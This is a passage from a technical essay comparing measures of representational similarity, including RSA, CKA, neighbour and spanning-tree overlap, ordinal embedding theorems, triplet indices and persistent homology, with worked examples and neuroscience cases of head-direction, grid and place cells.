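mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)| / k.

Here Nₖˣ(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in the first system. Chan and colleagues use a variant that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of items that appear in either set. The score depends on k, and it is always 1 when k is n − 1 because every item is then a neighbour of every other.

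You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, introduced a global counterpart, which they call H₀ skeleton overlap. It compares minimum spanning trees. To build one, go through the pairs of items from the closest to the farthest and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. The result always has n − 1 links and joins all n items with the least total length. If Tˣ and Tʸ are the sets of links in the two systems, the score is

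overlap = |Tˣ ∩ Tʸ| / (n − 1).

Both measures depend only on distance ranks, so applying any increasing function to the distances changes neither measure. They use less of the ranking than triplet and quadruplet indices, which compare relative distances directly.

To test whether the distances also match, You and colleagues multiply each shared neighbour or link by a weight, exp(−|log dˣ − log dʸ|/τ), where dˣ and dʸ are the link's lengths in the two systems after each system's distances are divided by their 90th percentile. A very large τ makes every weight close to 1 and recovers the original score. Lowering τ penalises mismatched lengths more, so the score gradually shifts from testing shared relations to testing metric agreement. You and colleagues class RSA with the measures that depend on numerical distances, but this is true only for some comparators, because RSA with Spearman's coefficient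 depends on ranks.

### Invariances side by side

Distances in the table are Euclidean unless a row specifies otherwise. The last column shows what a perfect score would establish about the items compared.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Shift | Common scaling | Any invertible linear map | A perfect score means that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, cosine comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Distances match up to scale |
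| RSA, Pearson | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Distances match up to scale and an added constant |
| RSA, Spearman or Kendall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Distance ranks match |
| RSA, cosine distance, Spearman | Yes | No | Yes | No | Ranks of the angles at the origin match |
| RSA, correlation distance, Spearman | Not in general | Not in general | Yes | No | Ranks of the correlations match |
| RSA, Mahalanobis distance, Spearman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the noise changes too | Ranks of noise-adjusted distances match |
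| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Distances match up to scale |
| RBF CKA | Yes | Yes | If σ follows the median | No | Distances match up to scale |
| CCA, mean squared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The narrower layer is an affine image of the other |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Distances match up to scale |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Each item has the same k nearest neighbours |
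| Spanning-tree overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The same pairs form the tree |

No measure in the table is invariant to every homeomorphism, so none tests for the topological grade alone. Spanning-tree overlap comes closest when the items lie on a line, because the tree then joins each item to the next and any continuous increasing function preserves it. In a plane, even stretching one axis can replace one link with another.

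Chan and colleagues define a level of analysis by its invariances, and hold that researchers may substitute any measure that respects them. But measures with the same invariances can disagree about which systems are alike, because invariances determine only which pairs of representations a measure must treat as identical, not how it grades the rest. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) applied four measures, all invariant to rotation and common scaling, to eleven language models of about seven billion parameters each. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the average rank correlation between the measures' patterns of similarity was only 0.35. On a programming test with two further models, it was 0.65.

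A measure's name may not be enough to tell which measure was used. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), who maintain a software library that standardises similarity measures, count at least twelve variants of CKA alone.

### Scoring the four events

The arrangement 0, 2, 6, 14, which doubles every distance in 0, 1, 3, 7, gets a perfect score on every Euclidean measure above. The other two arrangements compare with 0, 1, 3, 7 as follows.

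| Measure | 0, 2, 5, 11 | 0, 6, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, cosine comparator | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.997 | 0.26 |
| RSA, Spearman | 1 | 0.26 |
| RSA, Kendall | 1 | 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.998 | 0.67 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| One-nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 1 | 1 |

The scores for 0, 6, 9, 10 range from 0.20 to 1, although every measure compares the same four points. Linear CKA is much higher than Pearson RSA because of what it reduces to on a line, namely the squared correlation between the items' positions. Both arrangements have the events in date order, so their positions correlate at 0.82, and squaring this gives 0.67. RSA correlates distances, and the pairs that were close together in one arrangement are often far apart in the other. (CCA would give the same scores as linear CKA here, since on a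 line there is only one direction to stretch.)

The neighbour score is 0.5 because the nearest neighbour stays the same for A and D but changes for B and C. It would rise to 0.75 with two neighbours per item and to 1 with three. Spanning-tree overlap is 1 because the tree links A to B, B to C and C to D in both arrangements.

For 0, 2, 5, 11, the match is only ordinal, but the measures that depend on numerical distances are all within 0.004 of a perfect score, except Procrustes distance, which is 0.04. Noise in real data would easily hide a gap this small, so a Pearson or CKA score close to 1 is weak evidence that a resemblance is metric.

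## When does rank order carry as much information as distance?

Two sets of four items can have the same rank order of distances but different distances, as do points at 0, 1, 3, 7 and at 0, 2, 5, 11 on a line. With many items, the ranks can nearly determine the distances. Psychologists noticed this in the early 1960s while turning judgments of similarity into maps, and mathematicians proved it half a century later. But the proof relies on conditions that activation spaces often don't meet.

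### Maps from ranks

Multidimensional scaling represents items as points in a space of few dimensions, placed so that the distances between points correspond to the dissimilarities between items. According to Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, researchers using the early methods first converted the data into tentative distances with a function chosen in advance, and then looked for points at those distances. The function was the weakness of these methods, because if people confuse one pair of sounds twice as often as another, the first pair is not necessarily half as far apart.

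In *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962), Roger Shepard, who later proposed second-order isomorphism with Chipman, described a computer program that assumes only that the data always rise or always fall as distance increases, according to some fixed but unknown function. The program starts with N items in N − 1 dimensions, where it can match the ranks exactly. It then reduces the number of dimensions while trying to preserve the rank order of the distances. Meulman quotes Shepard's recollection that the process first settled on a stable arrangement on 17 March 1961, and from then on regularly gave "results of surprising precision".

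Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, made the fit measurable. His method starts from a trial arrangement with distances dᵢⱼ. It finds the numbers d̂ᵢⱼ that lie as close as possible to those distances while rising in the same order as the dissimilarities. It then moves the points to reduce the remaining mismatch, which Kruskal called stress:

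stress = √(Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²).

These two steps repeat until the stress stops falling. (Without the division, shrinking all the points together would make any arrangement look good.)

Surprisingly, ordinal data can produce a map with meaningful ratios of distance. Counting the constraints helps explain why. Fifty points in a plane have 100 coordinates but 1,225 distances between them, which form 749,700 pairs. Ranking the two distances in each pair gives an inequality that the coordinates must satisfy. With so many inequalities, the points can move only slightly before violating one.

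### The uniqueness theorem

Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture from the 1960s. Suppose that points in d-dimensional Euclidean space gradually fill a bounded, connected, open region, so that every spot in it eventually has a point arbitrarily close to it. For each n, take any other arrangement of n points in d dimensions whose distances have the same rank order as those among the first n points. Then some similarity (a combination of rotation, reflection, shift and change of scale) maps one arrangement onto the other with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

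On a line, rank order can carry as much information as distance because ranks can be used to find midpoints. Let the items fill the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends. Items left of the middle are closer to the item at 0, and items right of the middle are closer to the item at 1. Any arrangement with the same ranks preserves these comparisons, so its midpoint separates the same two groups of items. Repeatedly halving the intervals in this way locates the quarter points, the eighths and so on.

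Each halving adds a small error. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) shows that if every point in the interval is within α of an item, then a suitable similarity transformation puts every item within 2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2) of its true position. For 51 evenly spaced items, α is 0.01 and the bound is 0.16, or about a sixth of the interval. For 501 items, the bound is 0.023. This is a worst-case bound, but it suggests that a few dozen items may be too few to rely on.

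*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) retells Shepard's argument for higher dimensions. The argument assumes that items occupy every point of the space, so the items at a given distance from an item x form a sphere around x. A map that preserves the rank order of distances keeps equal distances equal, so it carries spheres to spheres. The only maps that do this are similarities and maps that include an inversion, which turns a sphere inside out. An inversion reverses the order of spheres that share a centre, which violates the rank order, so only similarities remain.

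Later work weakened the conditions. Arias-Castro and colleagues need only comparisons between two distances that share an item, such as "A is closer to B than to C". The items also don't have to fill a connected region. If they become dense in some small ball, the ranks fix the arrangement there, and the items in the ball then serve as landmarks for locating every other item from the ranks. Terada and Luxburg (2014) proved in *Local Ordinal Embedding* that local ordinal information is enough to reconstruct the whole arrangement in the limit of many items.

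Under these conditions the ordinal grade is equivalent to the metric one, because an arrangement that matches all the ranks must also match the distances, up to scale. But the theorem covers only perfect agreement, so it does not imply that the distances match to any particular accuracy when two dissimilarity matrices have a Spearman correlation of 0.9.

### Where ranks leave freedom

The theorem requires the items to fill a region of the space, so it does not apply to items on a curve in a plane, which fills no part of the plane. Suppose one network places dates along a straight line and another places them along the same line bent into a semicircle. The straight-line distance between two points on a semicircle always increases with the length of arc between them, so the two networks rank all distances identically, however many dates one adds. Yet no similarity turns a line into a semicircle.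 If we bend the four events at 0, 1, 3 and 7 round a semicircle, the distance from A to D falls from 7 times the distance from A to B to about 4.5 times. Points on a sphere, as when a researcher compares only the angles between patterns, need separate treatment for the same reason, and *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) studies when ranks determine them up to a rotation or reflection.

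Ranks leave even more freedom when there are many dimensions and few items. In n − 1 dimensions, n points can all be the same distance from one another, forming a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle for three points, a regular tetrahedron for four). Moving these points slightly can put the distances in any strict order. One way to produce a given order is to make each distance 1 plus a tiny amount that grows with its rank. Points with a given set of distances exist exactly when the centred matrix of dot products computed from those distances has no negative eigenvalues. For a regular simplex, n − 1 of the eigenvalues are equal and positive, and the centring always makes the remaining one zero. A small enough change in the distances keeps the other n − 1 positive, so the rearranged points exist.

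Four items have six distances, which can be ranked in 720 strict orders. All 720 can occur in three dimensions, but only 120 can occur on a line. Shepard's program could therefore always start with a perfect fit, but that fit was uninformative until the program had reduced the number of dimensions.

The relative sizes of the distances can change greatly while their rank order stays the same. Suppose each of the four events has an extra axis of its own, on which that event has the value h and the others have 0. This adds 2h² to the squared distance between any two events, which does not change the ranks. With h² = 500, the distances run from 31.6 to 32.4, so the longest is only 2 per cent longer than the shortest, where it used to be seven times as long. Spearman RSA between the old and new arrangements is 1, but linear CKA is 0.60. A network could do something similar by devoting some of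 its units to features that are peculiar to single items.

In many experiments, two layers could rank distances identically even though the ratios of those distances differ. For example, 100 images can span 99 dimensions in a layer with 4,096 units, which leaves enough freedom to change the ratios without changing the order. A perfect rank match would still be informative, because two layers are very unlikely to order all 4,950 distances between the images the same way by accident.

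Width only sets an upper limit on dimension, however, and the patterns in a wide layer may lie close to a flat subspace with few dimensions. Their distances are then much more constrained. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) notes that the matrix of squared distances among n points in d dimensions has at most n(d + 2) degrees of freedom, usually far fewer than its n(n − 1)/2 entries. It also proves that when n is greater than d + 2, the differences between the squared distances and their average determine the average. Adding the same constant to every squared distance therefore requires extra dimensions. Pearson RSA ignores such a constant, but when both sets of patterns have few dimensions, a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 between their squared distances still implies a metric match.

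Researchers can read the activations of artificial networks exactly, so the uniqueness theorem matters mainly when one side of the comparison consists only of ranks, as it often does with human judgments.

### Triplet and quadruplet indices

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose two scores that measure ordinal agreement directly. The triplet similarity index (TSI) compares two items by their distance to a third, the anchor, and is the proportion of such comparisons in which the same item is closer to the anchor in both systems. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) compares two pairs with no item in common, and is the proportion of comparisons in which the same pair is closer together in both systems.

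The table shows the TSI for 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 6, 9, 10. Each anchor has three other items and therefore three comparisons.

| Anchor | Others from nearest to farthest, 0, 1, 3, 7 | Others from nearest to farthest, 0, 6, 9, 10 | Comparisons that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | B, C, D | 3 |
| B | A, C, D | C, D, A | 1 |
| C | B, A, D | D, B, A | 1 |
| D | C, B, A | C, B, A | 3 |

Eight of the 12 comparisons agree, so the TSI is 0.67. Four items can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and one of these three comparisons agrees, so the QSI is 0.33. Kendall's τ uses all 15 comparisons. It is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total, so here it is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20, as in the previous section. As the number of items grows, quadruplets soon outnumber triplets. With 100 items there are about 24 times as many quadruplets, so Kendall RSA is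 almost the same as QSI on a different scale.

If two systems are unrelated and have no ties, each comparison has an even chance of agreeing, so the expected value of both indices is one half, regardless of the number of items or dimensions. If a proportion p of comparisons are tied in one system and q in the other, the expected value becomes pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2. A crude model that treats half of all comparisons as ties therefore scores 0.25 by chance against a system without ties, and cannot score above 0.5.

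Soares and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the TSI is 1 exactly when the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is 1 for every k from 1 to n − 2. An item's k + 1 nearest neighbours are its k nearest plus one more, so the sets for every k together give the neighbours' order. A single k gives much less information. In one of their examples, shuffling the items inside a tight cluster lowers the TSI but leaves the neighbour score at 1 when k is one less than the cluster's size.

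A perfect TSI is still weaker than a full match of distance ranks. If four items lie at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large, and the last one moves to D + 1, every item still ranks the others in the same order. The TSI is therefore 1, but the QSI falls to 1/3. Both disagreements are new ties, though moving the last item slightly closer would turn them into reversals and give the same score. Triplets cannot compare the distance within one pair to the distance within another, remote pair, because the two pairs share no item. This is consistent with the theorem that triplets suffice, because that theorem requires a ball packed with items and this example has only four.

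Both indices resist outliers. If 20 of 1,000 items move, however far, about 94 per cent of triplets (0.98³) and 92 per cent of quadruplets (0.98⁴) are unaffected. Soares and colleagues tested this with random points in 50 dimensions and with 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer, moving 2 per cent of the items by increasing amounts. TSI and QSI stayed high, while CKA and mutual nearest neighbours fell almost to zero. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the neighbour score, which they computed from dot products. A very distant item can have a large dot product with many others and so count as a neighbour of each, which would not happen with Euclidean distance.

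Another test compared independent random points while varying the number of points and dimensions. CKA and two variants of CCA spanned almost their entire range, sometimes coming close to 1, while TSI and QSI stayed near 0.5. A further test compared a vision transformer at successive stages of training with its final state. TSI and QSI started near 0.5 and rose to 1. When the final state came from a network with different starting weights, they rose but did not reach 1.

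They also tested three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar representations. Without further training, the models correctly classified 63.3, 68.1 and 75.4 per cent of a standard set of 50,000 images. TSI and QSI between images and labels rose with model size, as expected if better models align the two more closely. CKA dropped from the medium to the large model, as the number of dimensions rose from 512 to 768. The indices are easy to read if the chance level is also given. A value of 0.57 means that 57 per cent of comparisons agree, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

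Estimating the indices also takes little computation. A random sample of 18,445 triplets is enough to estimate the TSI to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however large the data set.

Soares and colleagues cite the uniqueness theorem as a reason to treat ordinal agreement as a measure of geometric alignment. The theorem gives little support for this in wide layers. Even a coarse grid with two positions along each of 500 axes has 2⁵⁰⁰ points, so no data set comes close to filling such a space. The indices measure ordinal agreement well in any number of dimensions, but they do not show whether the distances also agree.

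### What judgments of similarity can reveal

Human similarity data are often collected as triplets. A participant sees a reference stimulus and two others, and picks the one more similar to the reference. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2025) examines what can be inferred from these choices, assuming only that people pick the more similar stimulus more than half the time. It does not assume that a choice made 90 per cent of the time reflects a larger difference than one made 60 per cent of the time.

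They are cautious because applying an increasing function to all distances leaves every such choice unchanged but can change the number of dimensions and the curvature of the map that scaling produces. The line and the semicircle are a simple example. They therefore derive three indices directly from the choices, without building a map.

One index tests whether dissimilarity is symmetric, meaning that x is as dissimilar to y as y is to x. Suppose people find x more similar to y than to z, y more similar to z than to x, and z more similar to x than to y. If dissimilarity were symmetric, the dissimilarity between x and y (xy) would be smaller than xz, xz smaller than yz, and yz smaller than xy, which is impossible. Distances in an activation space are always symmetric, so in RSA they could not match even the rank order of such judgments.

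Another index tests for a strict hierarchy, like a family tree in which the distance between two items depends only on how far back their nearest common ancestor lies. In such a tree, two of the three distances among any three items are equal and the third is no larger. The remaining index tests for a looser kind of tree, in which distance is the length of the path along the branches. A straight line is a tree of this kind with no branching, so if the ranks rule out every such tree, they also rule out the claim that the stimuli vary along a single dimension, even when none of the distances are known.

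Victor and colleagues call a set of dissimilarities pointwise compatible with a model if each triplet comes out in the right order, and setwise compatible if one increasing function converts all the dissimilarities into the model's distances. The ordinal grade, as defined for dissimilarity matrices, requires setwise compatibility, but triplet judgments directly test only pointwise compatibility. As with TSI and QSI, data can meet the weaker pointwise standard without meeting the setwise one.

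### Does dissimilarity have ratios?

The distances between a network's activations have definite ratios, as do the distances between dates or between cities. It is less clear that the difference between beef and venison has a definite ratio to the difference between chicken and duck. If a domain's dissimilarities have only an order, no network can resemble it metrically, because there are no ratios to match. Mathematicians call such a domain an ordinal space. *Ordinal Spaces* (2024) studies these sets, whose pairs have an order but need not have numerical distances.

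Blumson (2018), in *Distance and Dissimilarity*, argues that dissimilarity in general does not behave like distance. It is easy to assign numbers to ordered dissimilarities so that they formally count as distances. The main hurdle is the triangle inequality, which requires that going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly. Squeezing all the numbers between 1 and 2 guarantees this, since any two of them add up to at least 2. But the squeeze works for almost any order, so it shows nothing about how much more dissimilar one pair is than another. (The nudged simplex relies on a similar trick, with a tighter squeeze.)

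Ratios of dissimilarities are meaningful only if dissimilarities can be added. If venison lies between beef and kangaroo and is equally dissimilar to both, then beef is twice as dissimilar to kangaroo as it is to venison. Two conditions make this work in general. Under segmental solvability, whenever a and b are at least as dissimilar as c and d, something lies between a and b that is exactly as dissimilar to a as c is to d. Under the Archimedean condition, a finite number of steps, however small, can lead from any item to any other. Given these conditions and some basic ones such as symmetry, the order of dissimilarities fixes their ratios, provided that dissimilarities add up along a row of intermediate items. This requirement rules out the semicircle and leaves the straight line, because straight-line distances between points on a semicircle do not add up.

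Blumson's dilemma is that the solvability and Archimedean conditions are not both satisfied, whether the items are only actual things or include merely possible ones. Among actual things, solvability fails because no actual meat lies between turkey and duck at exactly the right dissimilarity from turkey. Merely possible things can fill the gaps, but then the Archimedean condition fails. A possible library could contain every finite book, and no finite series of libraries, each differing from the last by one book, leads from an ordinary library to that one.

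One objection is that the conditions are sufficient for ratios but not necessary. Four items at 0, 1, 2 and 4 on a line violate solvability, yet the equalities among their dissimilarities fix all the ratios. Blumson replies that this is luck. If a, b and c are the only items, and b lies between a and c but closer to c, then b could be twice or three times as far from a as from c. Another objection is that one could admit only the possible things that fill gaps and leave out the infinite library. Blumson answers that dissimilarity would then have ratios only because of what one left out, whereas distance has them whatever exists.

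That reply matters for a general theory of dissimilarity, but it is a weaker objection to claims about a particular domain. Someone who compares a network with a range of colours needs the conditions to hold only within that range, where intermediate shades are plentiful and no two colours are infinitely far apart. Experiments must still establish whether large colour differences are sums of small ones. Until they do, data on which colours people find more alike can support a claim of ordinal resemblance, but not a metric one.

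## What can topology alone establish?

A topological claim requires less than an ordinal one. If a network's states form a closed loop over a full turn of headings, their topology matches that of the headings, even when the loop is lopsided and the distance ranks are wrong. Topology can also differ when the ranks are nearly the same, as in Brown and Farivar's flattened torus. But researchers have only a finite set of patterns, so they must estimate the topology of the space the patterns came from.

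### Finding a ring in scattered points

Suppose a layer responds to 12 hues, evenly spaced round the colour wheel, with 12 patterns evenly spaced round a circle of radius 1. As with the four events, we link every pair of patterns whose distance is within a chosen threshold to form a neighbour graph. We then fill in the triangle between any three patterns that are all linked to one another, the tetrahedron between any four, and so on.

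*Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) describes the resulting shape with Betti numbers. β₀ counts its separate pieces, β₁ its loops and β₂ the voids it encloses. A circle has one piece and one loop, a sphere has one piece and one void, and the surface of a torus has one piece, two loops and one void.

Below a threshold of 0.52, the 12 patterns are 12 separate pieces. At 0.52, each pattern links to its two neighbours, forming a ring. The number of independent cycles in a graph is the number of links minus the number of points plus the number of pieces, which here is 12 − 12 + 1 = 1. At a threshold of 1, each pattern also links to the patterns two steps away. The graph now has 24 links and 13 independent cycles, but 12 filled triangles close 12 of those cycles, so one remains and β₁ is still 1. The loop vanishes at 1.73, the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed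 in the circle, because filled triangles then cover the hole.

Persistent homology, the sweep through all thresholds described earlier, draws a bar for each feature from the threshold where it appears to the one where it disappears. The loop's bar runs from 0.52 to 1.73. Noise moves the patterns off the circle, so links form at uneven thresholds and small loops may open and quickly close. Researchers therefore attribute long bars to the underlying shape and short ones to noise. In an example from Naitzat and colleagues, ten points lie roughly on a circle, and scale is defined as half the linking distance. Separate groups merge at scales of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.39, and a loop appears at 0.39. Two bars are noticeably longer than the rest, one for the single piece and one for the loop.

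Bar lengths depend on the sizes of the distances. This mixture of topological and metric information is deliberate, because a method that registered every topological change, however small its effect on the geometry, would be useless on noisy data. For example, a pinprick in a sphere removes its void but barely affects its geometry.

A sample can also miss a ring that exists. If two neighbouring hues are missing from the 12, the loop appears only at a threshold of 1.41. If three are missing, it never appears, because the link that closes the ring forms at the same threshold as a triangle that fills it. Naitzat and colleagues cite a theorem that the sample density needed depends on how sharply the shape curves.

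Equal Betti numbers also don't establish that two shapes have the same topology, though different ones rule it out. A thin ring and a solid doughnut both have one piece and one loop, although the ring is one-dimensional and the doughnut is three-dimensional. Naitzat and colleagues compute Betti numbers modulo 2, as is common, which gives a torus the same numbers as a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside.

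### Topological RSA

In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) proposed a version of RSA that reduces the influence of very small and very large distances. Measurement noise affects very small distances most. Very large distances may matter little to a brain or network, because once two stimuli are easy to tell apart, moving their patterns farther apart makes them no easier to distinguish. Lin and Kriegeskorte compare a representation to a storage room, where related things need to be together but unrelated things can be apart in many ways.

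Their transform has a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*:

- if d ≤ l, the new value is 0
- if l < d < u, it is (d − l)/(u − l)
- if d ≥ u, it is 1.

With l = 2 and u = 6, the distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 between the four events become 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1. Setting l to zero and u to the largest distance only rescales the dissimilarity matrix. As the thresholds approach each other, the matrix approaches a plain neighbour graph, in which two items either are neighbours or are not. If both thresholds are low, they pick out only the closest neighbours, and if both are high, they pick out only the most distant pairs.

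A second descriptor replaces each distance with the length of the shortest path through the graph. Lin and Kriegeskorte demonstrated both descriptors on 40 imaginary stimuli arranged in a figure of eight. In one version the strands cross in the middle and form two loops, and in another they narrowly miss and form one. Each version came in a flat and a bent form. Ordinary dissimilarity matrices separated the flat figures from the bent ones but barely changed with the crossing. With l = 0 and u = 0.075, the transformed matrices reflected both differences. Path lengths were the most sensitive to the crossing, because it shortens the path between many pairs of stimuli.

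To test the descriptors on real data, Lin and Kriegeskorte used brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They took one person's matrix for one of eight visual regions and tried to identify the region by finding which region's average matrix, across the other 23 people, was closest. Guessing would be right one time in eight. They also tried to identify which layer a matrix came from, using ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network trained from different random starting weights. They sampled ten pairs of thresholds from each of five zones of the family and compared accuracy across the zones.

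| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | Topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive | No significant difference (p = 0.434) |
| Brain regions | Topology-sensitive and closest neighbours only | Topology-sensitive better (p = 0.0048) |
| Brain regions | Geometry-sensitive and closest neighbours only | Geometry-sensitive better (p = 0.0050) |
| Brain regions | Intermediate and closest neighbours only | Intermediate better (p = 0.045) |
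| Network layers, added noise below 0.2 | Topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive | No significant difference |
| Network layers, added noise of 0.2 or more | Topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive | Geometry-sensitive better |

The most accurate thresholds for brain regions were the 40th and 65th percentiles of the distances, though other settings did about as well. So the smallest and largest third of the distances seem to add little information about a region's identity beyond the middle third. The evidence is modest, because a non-significant difference among 24 people does not establish that two descriptors are equally good. A strict correction for the ten possible comparisons between zones would also leave only the second and third results in the table significant, both narrowly. In the network test, discarding distance information hurt performance when noise was high, which goes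 against one of the reasons for the method.

Lin and Kriegeskorte converted the distances to ranks before applying the thresholds, so even their geometry-sensitive descriptors were ordinal. Their topology-sensitive descriptors were close to neighbour graphs, which also depend only on ranks. In effect, the tests compared a full ranking of distances with a coarser one. A homeomorphism that reorders the distances would change both rankings.

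Lin and Kriegeskorte recommend topological descriptors for testing theories that predict only a topology. A theory that predicts a ring is compatible with infinitely many dissimilarity matrices, so ordinary RSA has no single matrix to test it against. They conclude that topological descriptors should not generally replace geometrical ones, and they give an example of what topology leaves out. The orientations of a striped pattern form a ring, but a visual system may devote more of its activity space to horizontal and vertical stripes, which are common in natural scenes. This makes the ring uneven without changing its topology. Brown and Farivar likewise present persistent homology as a complement to RSA.

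### Representation topology divergence

Representation topology divergence, which Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much two systems differ in which items are connected at each distance threshold. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, it starts from Euclidean distances divided by their 90th percentile. At each threshold, it compares the first system's neighbour graph with a combined graph containing every link from either system. It then adds up the ranges of thresholds over which items are connected in the combined graph but separate in the first system's. The default is to average the result over ten random subsets of 500 items. Swapping the two systems can change the value, so researchers usually average both directions. A value of zero means that the representations are equivalent.

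In the arrangements 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 6, 9, 10, the scaled distance between the last two points, C and D, is 0.62 and 0.11 respectively. At thresholds between these values, D is isolated in the first arrangement but connected to C in the combined graph, which contributes 0.51. The other direction gives 0.49, and averaging the two gives a divergence of 0.50. Yet the two arrangements match topologically and have identical spanning trees. A positive divergence can therefore arise when the same connections form at different distances, so it does not show that two topologies differ.

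The measure does track some things researchers care about. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes experiments on two convolutional networks in which the divergence between a layer's current and final activity fell during training. The divergence between trained models also rose with how often their predictions disagreed, though the survey calls for more experiments on this. Values are harder to compare between studies because, as *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) points out, the measure has no upper limit and depends on sample size. That paper proposes a normalised similarity score instead.

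### Heading, grids and places

A head-direction cell fires most when an animal's head points in a particular direction. Headings form a circle, so the cells' joint activity should form a ring if it mirrors them. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) found such a ring in recordings from mice without using the animals' headings. The ring persisted during rapid-eye-movement sleep, when the head was not turning, which suggests that the circuit itself maintains it. They also found that equal turns of the head correspond to equal steps along the ring, which is a metric property that a ring could exist without.

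A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and used persistent homology to show that the joint activity of a group with the same lattice spacing lies on a torus. Lin and Kriegeskorte describe the torus's two dimensions as corresponding to the two dimensions of the space the animal moves through.

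The torus, however, matches position within a repeating tile, not the topology of the room. Both the torus and an open floor are one piece, but the torus also has two loops and a void, which the floor lacks. Walking in a straight line for one lattice spacing brings the activity back to where it started, so many places on the floor share a point on the torus. Telling the tiles apart requires additional information, such as the activity of groups of grid cells with other spacings. The torus is strong evidence about how the circuit is organised, but a researcher who looked only for a topological copy of the room would have counted it as a failure.

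Place cells are one reason to ask whether a brain might represent only topology. Place cells with overlapping preferred locations tend to fire together, so one can build a shape from the groups of cells that fire together. If a rat's enclosure has an obstacle in the middle, the shape should have a loop around it. According to *Feasibility of topological data analysis for event-related fMRI*, both realistic models and recordings suggest that this joint firing contains topological structure.

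Finding the correct topology in a map cannot establish that the map is only topological, because a map with correct distances also has the correct topology. Testing this requires changing the distances and seeing whether the cells respond. Dabaghian, Brandt and Frank (2014) did this with rats on a track whose shape they could alter without changing which parts connected to which. The cells kept firing in the same order along the track whatever its shape. Dabaghian and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus provides a topological template, like a subway map, and that distances and angles come from elsewhere.

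The track experiment is good evidence that place cells can ignore some changes of distance, but other evidence counts against the view that they ignore distance altogether. O'Keefe and Burgess (1996) recorded the same place cells in rectangular boxes with sides of different lengths. A model in which each cell responds at fixed distances from particular walls explained most of their results, and those distances are metric information. Some firing fields did stretch along with the box, however, as one would expect of a topological map. Giusti and colleagues (2015) ranked the correlations between pairs of place cells and added links in that order. The loops and voids that appeared resembled those of points scattered in ordinary space and differed from those of shuffled correlations. The ranks thus carried geometric information, even while the animals slept or ran in a wheel.

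### One ring, many domains

Hues and times of day form rings, as headings do. If a layer's activity forms a ring, its topology fits all three domains, so topology alone can't show which one the layer represents. Lin and Kriegeskorte describe a similar case, in which a study found sphere-like activity in the primary visual cortex. It was less certain what the sphere represented, though its two dimensions "may reflect" the orientation and fineness of visual patterns.

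One reply is that every grade has this problem, as O'Brien's thermostat illustrates. Even a perfect metric match leaves more than one candidate, but topology leaves far more. A metric match between two evenly spaced rings leaves open only the starting point and direction. A topological match also allows any amount of stretching and compression.

A better reply is that the researcher knows which stimulus evoked which pattern, as well as the overall shape, and can test whether this pairing is continuous in both directions. The patterns for the 12 hues can be ordered round the ring in 19,958,400 ways, ignoring starting point and direction. All of these orderings have the same Betti numbers and the same bars, but only one keeps every hue next to its neighbours on the colour wheel. Comparing the bars of two systems therefore ignores the pairing, which is the most useful evidence. *Symmetric Divergence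 and Normalized Similarity* makes a related criticism of methods that discard the pairing between items in two layers.

*Tracking the topology of neural manifolds across populations* (Yoon, Roek and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for cases in which the shapes contain several loops. It matches a loop in one system to a loop in another, using dissimilarities between the systems as well as within each. The method can match loops between stimuli and neural activity, and it rejects a match when the feature is not intrinsic to one of the two systems, so two rings are not matched merely because they look alike.

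Pairing stimuli with patterns narrows the candidate domains, but the domain is then identified mainly by that link rather than by topology. Topology still rules out some candidates. A complete ring cannot be a continuous one-to-one image of loudness, because the quietest and loudest sounds would have to meet. But topology cannot distinguish between two circular variables that vary together in the experiment, such as the time of day and the direction of the sun. To distinguish them, the researcher has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

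### Classifiers that simplify their data

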